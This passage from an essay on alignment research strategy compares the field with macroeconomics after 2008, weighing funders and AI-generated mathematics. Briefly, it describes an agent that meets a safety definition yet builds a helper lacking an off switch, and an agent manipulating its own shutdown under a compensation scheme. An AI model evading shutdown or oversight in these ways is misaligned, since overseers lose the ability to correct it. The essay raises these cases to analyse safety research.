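The methods fail equally often in both cases. Optimists expect the share of failures that people can correct to stay high as models improve, and pessimists expect it to collapse at some level of capability. Developers could reduce the disagreement by measuring that share for each new model, for instance by planting faults and checking how often they catch one before it does damage. A falling share would be a warning even if the number of failures stayed low, though the share could also hold steady and then suddenly collapse.

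Surviving isn't enough for learning, either, as the missing financial sector in the Bank of England's COMPASS model showed.

### Who plays the central banks' part

Macroeconomists repaired their models partly because central banks needed better ones. A central bank uses its models, has to explain its mistakes in public, and doesn't depend on the profits of the banks it supervises. No organisation in alignment has all three of these features.

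AI companies come closest to being users. They train the models and can apply a better safety method soon after they learn of it. But they also sell the models, so they would lose money if a theory showed a product to be unsafe. Resolution gives this kind of conflict of interest as a reason for staying independent. If its researchers find only obstacles to alignment, it will be easier for them to say so loudly from outside the companies.

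Governments are a second candidate. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 of them, so many researchers were willing to respond to demand from a public body. However, £5.6 million of the money comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution doesn't influence which projects the institute chooses. Even so, it would be strange for a central bank to pay for research on financial crises with a donation from one of the banks it supervises. UK AISI also doesn't build frontier models, so it can ask for a theory and fund it but can't put it to use.

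Philanthropists pay for much of the work and can support ideas that no company wants, but the source of their money is a weakness. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that several major funders have much of their own wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher.

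The 2008 crisis made central banks want more research on crises. A crash in AI shares could instead reduce funding for alignment research just as people were learning what had gone wrong. One of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding may matter less if AI has slowed down. That would be true if disappointing technology caused the crash, but not if a serious accident did.

### What AI mathematics changes for theory

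Part of the case for experiment was always that theory is slow, but AI has changed that. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

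The proofs are also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, 63 percent of them full solutions. They estimate very roughly that each result took between \$100 and \$1,000 of computing. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, a result would cost around \$1,000 to \$11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

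A theorist with a clearly stated conjecture about agents now has a decent chance of getting it settled quickly. But much of the work in alignment theory is choosing the definitions needed to state a conjecture. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never disables its own off switch. An AI system proves that a certain design satisfies the definition, and a computer checks the proof. The agent then builds a helper with no off switch. The proof is correct, but the design is still dangerous because the definition didn't cover the helpers an agent might build.

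Ordinary mathematics has a mild version of this problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the original written problem. In alignment, there is often nothing to compare the formal statement with except a vague wish that the system behave well.

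The same limit would have applied to macroeconomics. The benchmark model of 2007 had no banks in it, and an AI system that solved all of its equations would not have added them.

Several of agent foundations' problems are at this early stage. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, one reader finds many of the field's problems either badly defined or too hard. The reader's example of a badly defined problem is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Since no such situation exists, theorists have to decide what properties a good answer should have before they can prove anything about it. Many of the other problems involve proving things about arbitrary computer programs, which vary so much that they have little structure to work with. A working mathematician in the discussion agreed.

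Resolution likewise thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are clearly worse at it than the best human researchers. But faster proofs can still help by showing sooner which definitions fail. Suppose a theorist tries ten definitions, and each takes a month to think of and five months to rule out. The search takes five years. If AI reduces the five months to a day or two, it takes less than a year. The paper *Corrigibility* shows how this might work. Armstrong's compensation formula looked promising until people noticed that an agent could gain by arranging its own shutdown. A search for counterexamples might have found this problem in an hour.

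The saving depends on mathematics being able to expose the failures. If a definition is consistent but describes the wrong thing, a faster prover will only produce more theorems about the wrong thing. Resolution proposes checking theory and experiment against each other, so that a mistake goes unnoticed only if both miss it. It says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but also that its theories will probably be toy versions of real systems, and that another experiment will still add something even after a formal proof. It warns that automation may not work in time, and cites *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* for some of the reasons.

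Finding a use for a theorem adds another delay. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results in October 2026, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. Leaving that understanding to AI would be riskier in alignment than in most of mathematics, because people relying on a safety theorem would have to trust an AI system's account of what it means.

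Researchers have started to use AI for alignment theory, but most of the published examples so far are early efforts. In the discussion among mathematicians, one participant announced Math for AI Safety, a public collection for which Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. This tests AI on posing questions, which is the harder part of the work. Someone also has to sort the problems, and the models tested in TASTE were at best barely better than chance at telling a good safety proposal from a weak one.

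Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, which includes work on how minds form concepts and on better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks this is worth trying but doesn't know how much it will help. One sign of success would be human theorists using a definition that an AI system proposed.
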